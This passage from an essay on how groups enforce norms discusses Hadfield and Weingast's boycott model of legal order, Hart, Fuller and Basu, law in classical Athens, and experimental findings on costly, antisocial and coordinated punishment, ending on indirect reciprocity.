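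A boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter the seller from cheating, but a boycott by both is enough. Suppose V = 100, P = 60 and c = 30, and everyone values a token next period at 0.9 of a token now. An honest seller earns 30 from each buyer in each period. That gives him 60 now and 60 next period, which is worth 54 now, for a total of 114. If he cheats one buyer, he earns 90 now. If only that buyer boycotts him, he still earns 30 from the other next period, worth 27 now, so his total is 117 and cheating pays. If both boycott him, his total is only 90. In general, if a token next period is worth δ now, deterring him takes both buyers when c is between δP/(1 + δ) and 2δP/(1 + 2δ). Here those limits are about 28.4 and 38.6.

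If the buyers threatened to boycott whenever either of them felt cheated, the seller could not predict what would make them feel cheated, so he could not avoid it, and buyer B could not check whether she would have made the same complaint in buyer A's place. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that publicly classifies the seller's actions as wrongful or not but has no power to punish anyone. Their examples include the English common law, village elders and a merchants' guild. When a buyer complains, the institution announces its classification, and in the next period each buyer decides whether to boycott.

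The common classification need not match either buyer's own view, but it has to come close enough to be worth her while. Let θ be the probability, in any period, that the seller has a chance to profit from something she considers wrong. Let r be the share of those wrongs that the institution also counts as wrongful. If nothing deters the seller, she expects to earn (1 − θ)V − P per period. If the threat of a joint boycott deters him from whatever the institution counts as wrongful, she earns rθV more. She gives up one period's profit by boycotting and gains rθV in every later period, so boycotting pays if

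r > [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV).

If θ is 0.2, she gives up 20 tokens by boycotting and gains 20r in each later period. Together those later periods are worth nine times as much as a single period now, so her total gain is 180r, and boycotting leaves her better off if r exceeds one ninth. She can therefore have good reason to enforce a standard that misses most of the wrongs she cares about. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the other buyer will keep boycotting too, the gain halves and r has to exceed two ninths. In the public goods game, if the three excuses are equally common and nobody free-rides without one, r for Ann's list is 1 for Ann and one half for Ben and Carla.

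By the time buyers can boycott, however, the seller has already done the damage, and refusing to buy from him will not undo it. In the model, a buyer boycotts anyway to show that the common classification still serves her. The other buyer and the seller don't know her r, which may fall as she learns more about how the institution decides. If she doesn't boycott, they infer that the classification no longer serves her and stop expecting joint boycotts, so both buyers lose their protection. She therefore has a reason to boycott even when the other buyer was the victim.

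A buyer's reason to join the boycott depends on her being needed. If there were ten buyers and any five could deter the seller, she could stay out and leave the boycott to the others. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that she would still lose something, because the others would trust the arrangement less, but they do not prove it. Never boycotting is also a stable outcome, and they don't explain how a group in that position could start. They describe their result as an existence proof, meaning that this kind of order is possible under the stated assumptions. Truth on the Market's *What is Law?*, a commentary on the article, places it within the two researchers' wider effort to separate law from the state, and a proof of possibility is useful for that purpose.

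Another simplification is that buyers complain only when they think the seller has wronged them, so no buyer has to worry about a standard that condemns too much. Ben does have to worry about this. If the list of excuses were empty, the group would punish everything he considers wrong, so his r would be 1, but it would also fine him if he held back because someone had cheated him. A fuller account of his choice would have to include the risk of that fine.

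The model starts from classification rather than rules because a rule is part of what it is meant to explain. When people say that a village has a rule against late delivery, they usually mean both that the villagers consider it wrong and that they will do something about it. Hadfield and Weingast separate these two things. The institution sorts acts into two classes, which they compare to a spam filter sorting e-mail, and the buyers' behaviour determines whether the classification has consequences. A statute that nobody enforces therefore classifies acts without producing an order. An order can also exist without written rules, if people can predict from past cases how the next one will be decided.

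### Hart's objection, and Basu's

The model explains everyone's behaviour by calculation. The seller avoids wrongful acts because he expects a boycott, and the buyers boycott because they expect to profit later. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had criticised this way of describing law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Someone watching traffic from outside might notice that drivers stop at red lights and that those who don't are often fined, and could then predict what drivers will do. But he would miss that they treat the light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who drives through. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view, and it resembles what Gibbard called accepting a norm. Hart thought that a theory that leaves it out cannot distinguish having an obligation from being forced by a gunman to hand over money.

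Hadfield and Weingast say they deliberately view law from outside because they want to explain how it produces order, not what makes it binding. This fairly answers part of the objection. If order is possible among people who comply only out of calculation, then order does not require everyone to accept the standard. Hart himself allowed that ordinary citizens might obey out of fear, provided that officials accepted the rules they use to identify the law.

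But the model is least helpful in explaining the officials' behavior. Hadfield and Weingast assume that whoever runs the classification institution has no stake in its decisions, and they leave the question of why such people would stay honest for later work. A judge might stay honest because she accepts the standard as binding on her, or because she fears that buyers will stop listening to her. But that fear works only if buyers can tell when she has taken a bribe. Hadfield and Weingast also assume that both buyers see everything the seller does. If no one can see a breach, fear of punishment gives the seller no reason to behave, but accepting the standard still might. The existence proof holds despite Hart's objection, but a real group would probably need more than calculation to keep its officials honest and to prevent breaches that no one can see.

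Even a state with police depends on people's expectations of one another, the economist Kaushik Basu argued in *Prelude to Political Economy* (2000). A new law works by changing those expectations, since it gives nobody any new physical power. A driver slows down because she expects a police officer to fine her, the officer expects his superiors to discipline him if he ignores speeding, and the superiors have similar expectations about others. For Basu, even the state amounts to a set of beliefs. If enough officials stopped expecting one another to enforce a law, it would have no effect, even if it were never repealed.

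On this view, armed enforcers need a shared classification of wrongful acts as much as boycotting buyers do. Hadfield and Weingast object only that Basu makes the enforcers' task too easy, because in his account each enforcer is content to do whatever the others do. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, buyers must also find the standard good enough to be worth enforcing. A police force probably includes some people who are content to follow the others and some who also need to find the standard worth enforcing.

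### What the institution has to be like

The seller has delivered late to A, and B must decide whether to give up a period's profit over it. Most of the features that the classification institution must have follow from what B would need to know before giving up that profit.

B needs to know how the institution classifies a late delivery, and that A and the seller know it too. The classifications must therefore be public, clear and consistent. Ambiguity does more damage than it would if B were acting alone. Suppose A reads the standard as forbidding the delivery and B reads it as allowing it. A boycotts alone and loses her profit for nothing. She also can't tell from B's failure to boycott whether B has given up on the standard or merely understood it differently. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) conclude in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that a legal order can tolerate much less uncertainty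 than its individual members could.

No set of rules settles every case in advance, so the group also needs a recognised way of reaching a final answer. Hadfield and Weingast call this "authoritative stewardship". A supreme court or a single respected person can provide it.

B is giving up profit today in return for protection later, so she has to believe that the standard will stay much the same, that it will apply to what the seller does from now on, and that the institution will decide as its published principles suggest. She also has to predict cases that only she has thought of. If she is the manufacturer that keeps no stock, there may be no past decision about her problem, but she can still estimate her r if the principles are general enough to reason from. When a case like hers comes up, she will want to explain why a delay of two days ruined her, because otherwise the institution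 may apply the usual four days. An open hearing lets her do that, and publicly stated reasons let the others adjust their predictions.

Hadfield and Weingast also require impartiality, on the ground that a biased judge is harder to predict. This is not always true, since a judge who always favours A is perfectly predictable. He fails in their model because B gains nothing by enforcing his decisions and will refuse to join the boycott. They argue for another feature, universality, on the ground that the standard has to protect the interests of everyone whose help in punishing is needed, and this is also the better argument for impartiality.

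Universality in this sense is much weaker than equality. If buyers A and B can together deter the seller, the standard can ignore a third buyer, C. In Hadfield and Weingast's example, A and B are members of an elite and C is a peasant. Their result does not rule out a stable order in which cheating the peasant does not count as wrong. The same reasoning applies to Basu's police, since a dictator may have to consider his officers' interests but not those of the people they arrest.

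Most of these features appear in a list from Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964). Fuller defined law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules, and he named eight features that rules need for it to succeed. Rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced. Hadfield and Weingast derive all of these except possibility, which does not come up in their model because the seller can always deliver what he promised. They add the single steward, impartiality, universality and the open hearing, which the philosopher Jeremy Waldron had also wanted to add to Fuller's list.

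Fuller's list is justified by what people need to guide their own conduct by rules, and Hadfield and Weingast's by what punishers need to act together. If an official explains a rule only to the seller, the seller can follow it, but the buyers cannot boycott him for breaking a rule they have never heard of. Publicity therefore matters even when everyone subject to the rule already knows it.

The model's support for the list is less clear than the 2014 article suggests. That article states that a group can reach this kind of order only if its institution has these features, whereas the 2012 article claimed to have shown only that clarity and uniqueness are sufficient. The 2012 article's case for the open hearing is a conjecture. Hadfield and Weingast also hypothesize that a state that relies entirely on its own force would drift away from the rule of law, because it no longer needs its citizens'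 help. If Basu is right, however, no state relies on force alone.

### From the campfire to the court

Small groups manage without this apparatus. Among the Ju/'hoansi, a hunter-gatherer people in northeastern Namibia, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner found that people enforced norms by criticising, mocking and complaining about offenders, and rarely by violence. Someone who mocks a stingy hunter at the campfire both punishes him and tells everyone present that he did wrong. Because they all hear it together, the judgment becomes common knowledge, as the cook's announcement did. If Ann, Ben and Carla belonged to such a band, they could argue about excuses after supper and might well settle on a list before the next round.

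Many anthropologists think early human groups worked in a similar way, although they infer this largely from foragers who survived into modern times. Agreeing through talk on what counts as wrong becomes harder once a group includes people who never meet, because they hear different verdicts. New trades also bring new kinds of dispute, which may take years to settle this way.

Hart argued that if a society has only rules of conduct, its members can't resolve doubts about what the rules are, can't change a rule on purpose, and have no one to decide whether somebody has broken one. His remedy was to add rules about those rules, for recognising what counts as law, changing it and deciding disputes. Hadfield and Weingast use a similar test to separate legal orders from other normative orders. By their definition, a group has a legal order when an identifiable person or body deliberately classifies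 which acts are wrong and people largely avoid those acts.

The body that settles which acts count as wrong can be very modest. Medieval Iceland had no king or police, but it had a Law Speaker, who recited a third of the law from memory at each year's general assembly and answered questions about it. People who won a judgment had to enforce it themselves, with whatever help they could find. Hadfield and Weingast cite the Law Speaker as an example of an authoritative steward.

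They do not model how a group moves from the campfire to the Law Speaker, but they do say that a group has no reason to make this move if everyone already agrees on what counts as cheating. People then only need to pass on news of who has cheated. By this reasoning, a large group of like-minded traders could manage with gossip, while a small group whose members have very different needs might want a judge.

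Most people answer to several authorities at once, and many societies have lasted for centuries without settling which one has the final say. In medieval Europe, kings, bishops, manorial lords and merchant guilds all held courts. This seems to count against the claim that a group needs a unique classification of which acts are wrong.

Hadfield and Weingast reply, in *Microfoundations*, that a legal order need not cover every subject or be supreme in its territory. For a medieval merchant, the relevant community might be his guild or the people trading at one fair. Their reply covers authorities that govern different matters, such as a church that decides how its members dress and a state that decides whether they may hit their children, but not authorities that judge the same act differently. Suppose Ann and Ben follow the village elders and Carla follows her priest. All three will punish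 what both authorities condemn, but only Ann and Ben will punish what the elders alone condemn, and only Carla will punish what the priest alone condemns. The group deters free-riders only where the authorities agree. That may be enough if they agree about theft and violence.

Duelling is a harder case. Kings and churches in Europe condemned it for centuries, while gentlemen went on despising any man who refused a challenge. A gentleman could face punishment from one side for fighting and from the other for not fighting. In the model, disagreement among the players leaves the free-rider free to do as he likes, but the gentleman was not free, because each standard had enough enforcers to put pressure on him. The model cannot represent this, because its only alternative to the common classification is no deterrence at all. A narrower version of the uniqueness claim still holds, which is that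 people whose punishments must be combined to deter an act need to classify that act in the same way. The gentlemen agreed with one another about duelling, and the magistrates presumably did too.

### Athens

We can compare the model with classical Athens, a large community that had courts but little official force. *Law and Order in Ancient Athens* (Lanni, 2016) describes a city with no professional police and no public prosecutor, where nearly every step of a legal case depended on private initiative. Athens was nevertheless remarkably peaceful by both ancient and modern standards.

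An Athenian who wanted the law enforced generally had to go to court himself. For many offences any citizen could prosecute, even if the offence had not harmed him, though he risked a heavy fine if he won less than a fifth of the votes. Each side addressed a jury of several hundred citizens chosen by lot. No judge instructed the jurors, and they voted without discussing the case. The court decided publicly who was in the right and left much of the enforcement to citizens. The city carried out executions, but a man who won a private suit usually had to collect his award himself.

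This system came close to collapse at the end of the fifth century BC. Oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411. After Sparta defeated Athens in 404, a second group, the Thirty, seized power and killed many opponents before the democrats returned in 403. During the crisis, Athenians appealed to the *patrios politeia*, the constitution of their fathers. *Institutional Change and the Roots of the Athenian Rule of Law* interprets this appeal as a commitment to the city's laws, which the Athenians later built into a self-enforcing constitution. The article credits that constitution with political stability and economic recovery.

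Some of the rules they adopted survive in a speech Andocides gave in his own defence a few years later. Officials could not apply an unwritten law, and a decree of the council or the assembly could not override a law. Nobody could propose a law aimed at one individual unless 6,000 citizens approved it by secret ballot. The laws applied from 403 onwards, and the Athenians inscribed them where people could read them. These rules fit Fuller's requirements that laws be public, consistent, general and prospective. The Athenians had just lived under the Thirty, so they had good reason to want such rules whether or not the rules also helped coordinate punishment.

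Athens fits the model's requirement of clarity less well. Athenian laws often named an offence without defining it, jurors gave no reasons for their verdicts, and later juries did not have to follow earlier ones. In 399 BC a jury condemned Socrates for impiety, and as far as historians can tell the law did not say what impiety was. A citizen who tried to predict his own case from past verdicts, as a buyer does in the model, would have learned little from them. Perhaps Athenians agreed well enough about most offences without definitions, or perhaps a clear final verdict matters more than a clear law. If either is true, Hadfield and Weingast ask for more clarity than a working legal order needs.

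Universality, in its narrow sense, fits better. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had far fewer legal rights than male citizens, whose cooperation the courts depended on most. But by the middle of the fourth century, the Athenians had opened a special procedure for maritime trade to foreign merchants, who helped supply the city with grain. One would expect this if protection goes to those whose participation matters, though one would also expect it of any city that wanted to attract traders.

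Athens shows that a large community can keep order with hardly any police. It is harder to know how much of that order came from the courts and how much from gossip, shame and neighbours who had known one another for years. Lanni gives law and formal legal institutions a larger role than most historians do. If she is right, the Athenian courts did much of what the model's institution does, though with vaguer laws.

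### Stability and change

A classification that never changes will eventually fit the group's members badly. When the four-day delivery standard first appeared, it may have matched what nearly every buyer wanted. As more manufacturers stop keeping stock, the standard permits more of what they regard as cheating. Their r falls, and in time some of them will no longer think a boycott is worthwhile.

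Frequent change also makes people less willing to enforce a standard. In the earlier example, a buyer would boycott if r exceeded one ninth. Suppose she now believes that in each period there is a one-in-three chance that the institution will switch for good to a standard useless to her. Her expected future protection is then worth only 1.5 times one period's protection now, instead of nine times. Boycotting costs her 20 tokens and brings her 30r, so r has to exceed two thirds. She may therefore stop enforcing a standard that she would have enforced before despite its many gaps, even though the standard has not yet changed.

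*Engineering the Rule of Law in Ancient Athens* describes the same trade-off, in which the rule of law makes commitments more credible but makes it harder to adjust to new information. The article uses this trade-off to explain the design of Athenian institutions. It opens with Plato's comparison of the law to an obstinate and ignorant tyrant who tries to make one rule last for all time.

After the restoration of democracy, the Athenians made their laws difficult but not impossible to change, and an ordinary vote of the assembly was no longer enough. Anyone proposing a new law had to display its text in public and have any conflicting law repealed. A panel of citizens chose between the new law and the existing one after appointed speakers had defended the existing law. Another citizen could prosecute the proposer if the new law was harmful. A merchant could therefore see a change coming and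 argue against it.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, people learn more about the standard over time but never expect it to change, so the model cannot show how much change a group can survive. The calculation above suggests that enforcement depends on how likely people think it is that a change will leave them unprotected. A group could then revise its standard quite often and still enforce it, if the members it relies on to punish violations expected the revisions to keep protecting them.

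## Who punishes, and when punishment supports cooperation

Ann, Ben and Carla will each spend 2 tokens to fine a free-rider, and the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model give up a period's profit because they expect to gain from it later. A player who expects no later gain and cares only about tokens would not pay. In the last round of a game, or among strangers she will never meet again, fining a free-rider costs her tokens, and only other people benefit if the free-rider then behaves better. For more than two decades, economists have tested whether real people pay anyway.

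Many people punish free-riders. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) ran public goods games in which some groups stayed together and others changed from round to round. When players could fine one another, average contributions ranged from 50% to 95% of their tokens. In a second study, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would punish when they could not profit from it. As Elster (2005) explains, players in many experiments of this kind are anonymous and never face the same partners twice, so if a fine makes a free-rider behave better, only his later partners benefit. In the 2002 study, cooperation flourished when players could fine one another and broke down when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter called such fines "altruistic punishment" because of their effect, though the evidence pointed to anger at free-riders as the motive.

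In these games the free-rider had cost the punisher money, but in third-party punishment the breach has not directly harmed the punisher. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher studied this kind of punishment in 2004 with students in Zurich. One player received 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them on fining the first player, who lost three points for each point spent. Whenever the first player gave less than half, about 60% of the third players fined him. If he gave nothing, he lost 42 points on average and kept 58, slightly more than the 50 he would have had by sharing equally.

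In another of their experiments, two players each had 10 points and could either keep them or give them to the other player. The experimenters tripled any points given. A player who kept his points while his partner gave hers ended with 40, compared with 30 if he had reciprocated. Of the third players, who were outside this exchange, 46% fined him, and the average fine of 10 points cancelled his gain. When both players kept their points, only 21% of third players fined them, and the average fine was under 2 points. The third players therefore judged keeping points differently depending on what the partner had done. They were enforcing something like "contribute if others do", which does little to help a group in which nobody contributes yet.

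Victims punished harder than outsiders. For every 10 points the first player kept beyond an equal share, the victim took about 14 points from him and an outsider took about 6. A single victim could make every unequal split unprofitable, but a single outsider could not, so outsiders usually have to act together to deter unequal splits.

### Punishment in different societies

The subjects in these experiments were nearly all students in rich countries. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran similar games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including foragers, herders, farmers and city workers. The stake was a day's wage. In their third-party game, one player divided the stake with another, and an observer who had received a sum equal to half the stake could pay a tenth of the stake to reduce the divider's payoff by three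 tenths of the stake.

Two thirds of the observers paid to punish a divider who gave nothing. About 28% did so among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, compared with more than 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, people punished unequal divisions more often than equal ones. Differences in age, sex, education, income and similar factors explained little of the variation between populations.

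These figures measure how willing people are to punish, not whether punishment deters. A divider who kept everything and paid the fine still had 70% of the stake, more than the 50% he would have had by sharing equally. Henrich and colleagues also found that populations that punished more gave away more in a game without punishment. People may learn to be generous through punishment, or a strong norm of sharing may lead them both to give and to punish.

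In another game, the second player could reject the first player's offer, leaving both with nothing. In six of the 14 non-student populations, people became more likely to reject offers as the offers rose above half the stake. In two of these six, about half the people or more rejected an offer of the entire stake. Whatever the explanation, someone used to how Zurich students play would misjudge which offers cause offence in these populations.

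In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found a similar problem in the public goods game, where it undermined cooperation. They recruited 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four played the same game as Ann, Ben and Carla, with ten rounds that allowed fines at the same price and ten without fines. Players could see what the others had contributed but not who had fined them.

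People in all 16 cities fined free-riders, and the cities differed only modestly in how heavily they did so. They differed far more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which means fining someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. In Boston and Melbourne this was rare. In Muscat and Athens, players fined such people about as heavily as they fined free-riders. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities:

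| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When players couldn't fine each other, Melbourne had the lowest contributions of the 16 cities, but the option to fine nearly tripled them. In five cities, that option made no significant difference. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90), and fines changed free-riders' behaviour less there. That makes sense, because a free-rider has little reason to contribute more if contributors get fined too.

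### Agreement on who deserves it

The comparison between cities shows that willingness to punish is not enough to sustain cooperation. Players in Athens spent tokens on fines, but their fines did not consistently favour contributing. They may have disagreed about who deserved punishment, but this is less certain, because Herrmann and colleagues inferred motives from behaviour and did not ask players what each of them owed.

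Revenge is their leading explanation. In most cities, players who had been fined in one round fined contributors more in the next, and this effect was clearly significant in seven of the 16. A fined player could not see who had fined him, but he could guess that it was one of the high contributors. Some of these players may have thought the fine was unjust, like the unlucky player who put in the last 10 tokens she had. Others may have known they were free-riding but thought a stranger had no business fining them for it. When people agree about who did wrong but not about who may punish it, their fines will still start feuds.

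Other antisocial fines probably had motives other than revenge. Since a fine costs its target three times what it costs the punisher, a competitive player can fine others to get ahead of them. Some people punish generous players for making them look bad, and some punish anyone who behaves unusually. A player who contributed 5 tokens may also fine another who contributed 5 to get him to contribute more, which is antisocial by this definition even though its purpose is cooperative.

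Survey data give some support to the idea that shared norms matter. Herrmann and colleagues measured how strongly residents of each country condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. Where people condemned these more strongly, players fined free-riders more and contributors less. Players also fined contributors less where people had more confidence in the police, courts and contracts. In cities where players often fined contributors, they contributed less even in the first round, before any fines, so they seem to have arrived with different expectations.

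With only 16 cities, it is hard to separate the effect of one national trait from another. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but points out that China has little antisocial punishment and little democracy. A more direct test would compare groups whose players agreed beforehand on what each of them owes, including what someone who has lost tokens owes, with groups that had no chance to agree. If disagreement causes antisocial punishment, fines on contributors should fall most in the groups that agreed. If players fine contributors to get ahead of them, an agreement about contributions should change little.

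### What punishment costs the group

Even well-aimed punishment can leave a group poorer. When a player spends one token on a fine, her target loses three, so the group loses four. Each extra token contributed to the pot makes the group only 0.6 tokens richer, so each token spent on fines has to bring in nearly seven extra tokens of contributions for the group to break even. The group loses nothing when the threat of a fine is enough, so punishment helps most when a few early fines keep people contributing for many rounds.

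In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues measured how often the gains from punishment exceed the losses. They varied 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of fines and whether players could talk, whereas earlier researchers had usually varied one or two at a time. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 combinations of these features, each with and without punishment.

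Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' tokens in the first wave of experiments, and from 74% to 82% in a second wave. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. In the four-player game, that would be a loss of about one token per player. The fall in the second wave was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and only marginally significant.

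Results varied widely around these averages. In one of the second wave's settings, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, while in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. Whether punishment works therefore depends on the setting, even among people recruited in the same way who use the same software.

Whether players could communicate predicted punishment's effect on earnings better than any other single feature. It also affected how other features mattered, such as how much a longer game improved punishment's effect. Players may use talk to agree on what each of them owes, which would make fines more accurate, or to persuade one another to contribute, which would leave less for fines to achieve. Either way, an experiment that forbids talking is a poor guide to what punishment does in most groups, where people talk all day.

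### Why anyone pays

The simplest explanation is that people like punishing. *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* (Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter, 2002) defines "strong reciprocity" as a tendency to cooperate if treated fairly and to punish people who don't cooperate. This explanation fits the anonymous experiments, where punishers had nothing else to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites brain-imaging studies in which punishing free-riders tended to activate reward circuitry.

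A taste for punishing, however, also needs explaining. People who have it pay to fine others, and people without it share the benefits, so we would expect the taste to die out unless something offsets this disadvantage. Perhaps groups with many punishers did better than other groups. Or perhaps our ancestors mostly dealt with people they would meet again, so punishing usually benefited the punisher, and people now keep the habit in laboratories where it doesn't. Either explanation must also account for antisocial punishment, because a taste for punishing free-riders doesn't explain why players in Muscat punished contributors. *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods game* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) examines how this kind of punishment evolves.

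People might instead punish because others would punish them for failing to, as in Axelrod's meta-norms. This threat could sustain punishment once it is established. But it could sustain almost any rule, including a costly and useless one, so it can't explain why groups so often punish free-riding in particular. It also has trouble explaining why players fined free-riders in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment. Players could not see who had failed to fine a free-rider, so nobody had reason to fear punishment for not fining one.

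Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2016 that third parties punish to show that they can be trusted. Suppose Carla pays to fine someone who cheated Ben. Ann sees this, concludes that Carla takes cheating seriously, and chooses her as a business partner. Carla may profit from the partnership by more than she paid for the fine. This works only if punishing cheating is less worthwhile for a cheat than for an honest person. It may be, because a cheat gains less from attracting a partner he expects to lose as soon as he cheats her. Ann must also agree that the person Carla fined deserved it, or she will take Carla for a bully.

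If people punish to look trustworthy, we would expect them to do something else when that makes them look better, and there is fairly good evidence that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that observers think more highly of third parties who help victims than of those who punish offenders. In some experiments, third parties who could do either preferred to reward people who kept a norm rather than punish people who broke it.

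Punishers may also be signalling to one another that they still support the common standard, as buyers do in Hadfield and Weingast's model when they boycott a seller. If this is why people punish, they should punish most when others have begun to doubt that support, and when the people watching are those whose help they will need. Comforting the victim would be a poor substitute, because it doesn't show whether the comforter will join the next boycott. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction.

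These explanations are compatible, since one person may punish for several reasons at once. The two signalling accounts have more difficulty explaining anonymous punishment, since nobody learns who punished. Their defenders have to argue that people bring to the laboratory habits they formed where others could see them. That is plausible, but such habits look much like a taste for punishing, at least during the experiment.

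### Punishing together

In most of these experiments, each player decides whether to fine others without knowing what the other players will do. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles published a model in 2010 in which willing punishers first signal that they are prepared to act, and punish only if enough others have signalled too.

In the four-player game, suppose a contributor can raise her hand at a cost of 0.1 tokens, and she spends 2 tokens on a fine only if the other two contributors also raise their hands. If she is the only one willing to punish, she loses 0.1 tokens instead of 2. If all three raise their hands, their fines make free-riding unprofitable. Once the free-rider starts contributing, each of the three earns 32 tokens per round instead of 24. Each has spent 2.1 tokens to gain 8 in every later round, minus the cost of continuing to raise their hands.

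This arrangement makes punishment much less risky, so willing punishers can survive while they are still rare. It also reduces the second free-rider problem if the fine requires all three contributors, because each is then needed, just as both buyers were needed for the boycott. But a player who raises her hand and then keeps her 2 tokens does better than one who pays, so either the signal has to be hard to fake or the others have to see who paid.

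Players also learn from the signals whether others judge the act as they do. A player who wants revenge on a high contributor raises his hand, sees no other hands, and drops the matter. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, his fine would have gone through, because all players chose their fines simultaneously and any of them could act alone. The free-rider also learns more from a joint fine, because it is harder to dismiss as spite than a fine from one person when everyone else in the group has agreed to it. Taking revenge on all of them is expensive, too. But if three of four players share a prejudice against the fourth, the same procedure will help them act on it.

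Experimental subjects seem to like coordinated punishment. The University of Nottingham's page *Professor Simon Gächter* lists a 2019 article by Lucas Molleman, Gächter and others whose title states its finding, *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*.

### Outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala objected in 2012 that individuals rarely engage in costly punishment outside the laboratory. He accepted that people punish free-riders when an experimenter gives them a simple and anonymous way to do it, but denied that this shows how real communities sustain cooperation.

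Much of the field evidence supports him. When the Ju/'hoansi whom Wiessner studied criticised or mocked someone, each speaker gave up very little, particularly when several people joined in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites other ethnographic studies that found third-party punishment rare in small societies. Some anthropologists think that where it does occur, people use it to restore peace and compensate the victim as well as to deter offenders. In the laboratory games, the tokens taken from a free-rider disappear, and nobody apologises or pays anyone back.

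In large societies too, people asked to record breaches of norms in their daily lives rarely reported confronting the offender. They were more likely to gossip about him or avoid him. Those who did confront an offender were usually the victim or cared about the victim. The laboratory finding that victims punish more than outsiders therefore also holds in daily life, but outsiders punish strangers much less often there than in the Zurich experiments, where they paid to do so.

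The Turkana, herders in East Africa, are the best-known counterexample. Their men go on cattle raids in which a coward or deserter leaves the danger to others. They have no central government to discipline him, and many of the raiders are neither relatives nor close acquaintances. In a 2011 study, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that the community punishes such men with fines or with beatings by men of their own age group. This severe punishment supports cooperation on a large scale. But the punishers act as a group, after people have talked about what the man did, so the case fits coordinated punishment better than the lone punishment of the early experiments.

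Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Peter Richerson made roughly this reply to Guala, arguing that the punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and still requires sacrifice from those who punish. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Guala's objection succeeds against the claim that communities depend on individuals who punish free-riders alone and at a sacrifice to themselves, but it doesn't show that communities could do without punishment. If every Turkana warrior knew that deserters got beaten and none deserted, an anthropologist would never see a beating, even though the threat would be doing much to prevent desertion.

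The early experiments don't show how much that threat matters, because they removed nearly every other sanction. Players who couldn't fine a free-rider also couldn't scold him, warn others about him or refuse to play with him. The collapse of cooperation in games without fines shows what happens when people have almost no sanctions. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiments, where some groups could talk and some could reward one another, players without the option to punish still contributed 73% of their tokens on average. Their games differed from the earlier ones in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

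People probably enforce norms from day to day mostly through criticism, gossip and avoidance. These are the methods they report using, and they largely avoid the problem of who will bear the burden of punishing. Many people enjoy gossip, and avoiding a cheat often saves money, unlike boycotting a seller who would have treated the boycotter honestly. Heavier sanctions seem to matter most when an offender gains enough to tolerate a bad reputation, or when people can't avoid him, as when a raiding party has to depend on a man who may run away. Groups then tend to punish together or leave it to officials. In societies with formal institutions, according to work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, third parties punish breaches of written rules much more readily than breaches of unwritten ones, which they mostly leave to gossip.

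Sanctions that take little effort, such as gossip, depend on shared judgment at least as much as fines do. A free-rider fined 15 tokens loses them whether or not anyone else thinks he deserved it. But if Carla tells Ann that he kept his tokens and Ann thinks he had a good excuse, he loses nothing, and Ann may start to avoid Carla.

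## Reputation when observers disagree

Gossip hurts a free-rider only if the people who hear it treat him worse. If they refuse to help him when he needs it, he has a reason to behave well even among people he will never meet again. Biologists and economists call this indirect reciprocity. People help those in good standing and refuse those in bad standing, and observers then judge each act of help or refusal.

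Most models of indirect reciprocity use a game in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Suppose helping costs 1 token and brings the recipient 5, and everyone is a donor as often as a recipient. If everyone helps, each person gains 4 tokens from one turn in each role, compared with nothing if no one helps. Each donor still saves a token by refusing, so this is a cooperation problem.

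Reputation can solve this problem if people know one another's reputations often enough. Suppose donors help everyone except those they know to be in bad standing, and a donor knows the recipient's standing with probability q. A player who always helps receives 5 tokens and pays 1. A player who never helps pays nothing but receives 5 tokens only when the donor doesn't know his standing, so he receives 5(1 − q) on average. He does worse than the helper if q exceeds one fifth. In general, q has to exceed c/b, the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient, a condition that goes back to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's work in 1998. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives a similar condition for players who almost always know one another's standing, where the weight they give to future payoffs has to exceed c/b.

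### Judging a refusal

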